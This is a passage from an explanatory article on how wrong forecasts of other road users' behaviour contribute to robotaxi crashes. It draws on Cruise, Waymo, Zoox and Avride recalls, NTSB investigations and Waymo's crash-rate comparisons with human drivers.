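Steering right helps if the other car crosses the lane and leaves a space behind it, and the robotaxi's plan was presumably based on that forecast. If the other car stops, steering right brings the robotaxi closer to it. Braking early in a straight line would have been useful in either case. Contingency planning is meant to find a first step like this that works for both outcomes, but without the distances nobody can say whether braking alone would have prevented the crash.

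Once the Cruise car was partway across the junction, stopping left it exposed if the oncoming car went straight on, and continuing might have left it exposed if that car turned right. Cruise says the software chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision. The better option was to wait a few seconds before entering the oncoming car's possible paths, which would have been safe whichever way the other driver went.

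### Recalls and investigations in 2026

Most of the robotaxi recalls of 2026 involve the condition of the road rather than the behaviour of other drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall Waymo filed after an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April. Waymo filed another in July about driving at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect heavy smoke (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Waymo filed two more recalls days after California barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that they concern closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone is directing traffic by hand. None of these faults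 appears to be a wrong forecast of what another road user would do.

A recall by Avride, a smaller developer, comes closer to involving a wrong forecast. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) concerns sideways manoeuvres that could make a car collide with road users in the next lane, sometimes with little warning for the person supervising it. According to NHTSA's summary (2026), the software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. This behaviour could come from a model that forecast that the other driver would make room, sensors that missed the other vehicle, or a planner that accepted too small a gap. NHTSA has also opened an investigation into the Avride system that covers technical and operational causes.

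Two investigations of Waymo involve children or places where children cross. In one, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions in a school zone in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary information, released in March. As in the Uber crash, the pedestrian was away from a junction, but this isn't evidence that the software made the same mistake. A child can appear too late for any forecast to help, and a careful driver in a school zone would slow down before seeing a child.

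NTSB's other investigation concerns Waymo cars and stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. A car that obeys this law doesn't need to forecast whether a child will run out, so the law protects against forecasting errors as well as impatience.

### Causes that overlap

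Recall reports rarely distinguish a wrong forecast from the other faults involved. In all three of their reports on wrong predictions, Cruise and Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) in the field for the cause of the defect. The only explanation is in the company's general description, which is usually a paragraph or two long.

NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash traced the software's failure to predict a pedestrian's path to three causes: its classification of the pedestrian was unstable, it lost the pedestrian's earlier positions, and it assigned no goal to people crossing between junctions. Only the last is directly a mistake about how people behave. A short company account might have included only the failed prediction, without these causes.

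Zoox listed a similar mixture of causes in December 2025, when it recalled 332 vehicles for crossing lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. It had found 62 instances and no collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes them to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The mislabelling looks like a perception error, and it also involves a forecast, because labelling a vehicle as double-parked implies that it will stay where it is. If that vehicle is actually waiting in a queue, a car that drives around it has acted on a wrong forecast.

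The cases are also a biased sample. A wrong forecast normally reaches the public record only if it contributes to a crash and the company or an investigator identifies it. Forecasts that only cause sharp braking or do no harm stay in company data. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed its left-turn recall after NHTSA suggested that a recall was the right way to inform the public. The few known cases can show how wrong forecasts lead to crashes, but not how often they do.

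### Waymo's crash rates

Fleet-wide crash rates avoid this bias because they count every reported crash of a given severity, whatever its cause. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, using 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The comparison excludes freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
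|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive within each city, and raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. It doesn't make the second adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its cars' advantage on those measures probably looks slightly smaller than it is.

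Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although their rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, but they run to 2026 and count a different kind of crash, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

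These are strong results for the driving system as a whole, but they can't show how much its forecasts contributed. Waymo's cars don't get drunk, tired or distracted, and they can look in every direction at once. Any of these differences from human drivers could reduce crashes even if the forecasts were no better than a person's. Quick reactions can also make up for a poor forecast if there is room to brake.

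The breakdown by type of crash gives a little evidence about the role of forecasting. At junctions, where a driver most needs to anticipate others, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. For pedestrians, the figures were 7 and 93. Good forecasts may well have contributed to these differences, but stopping at every red light would also reduce crashes.

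The advantage was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases in which another driver hit its car from behind, perhaps because the Waymo car had braked for a false threat. The count does not distinguish crashes caused by needless braking from those caused by an inattentive driver behind. Shepardson mentions two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists after Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly, though he does not say why they braked.

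Forecasting errors could also become much more or less common with little effect on the overall injury crash rate. Waymo's rate of 0.67 corresponds to about 182 injury crashes. If 1 in 20 of these resulted from a wrong forecast, eliminating all of them would lower the rate only to 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two contacts with the towed pickup injured nobody, so the injury figures don't include them.

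A more direct method would be to replay each crash in simulation, correcting only the forecast. If the car then avoided the collision, the wrong forecast helped cause the crash. Uber did something similar for the Tempe crash, but the software it tested had better detection and classification as well as better forecasts, so the simulation could not show how much each improvement contributed.
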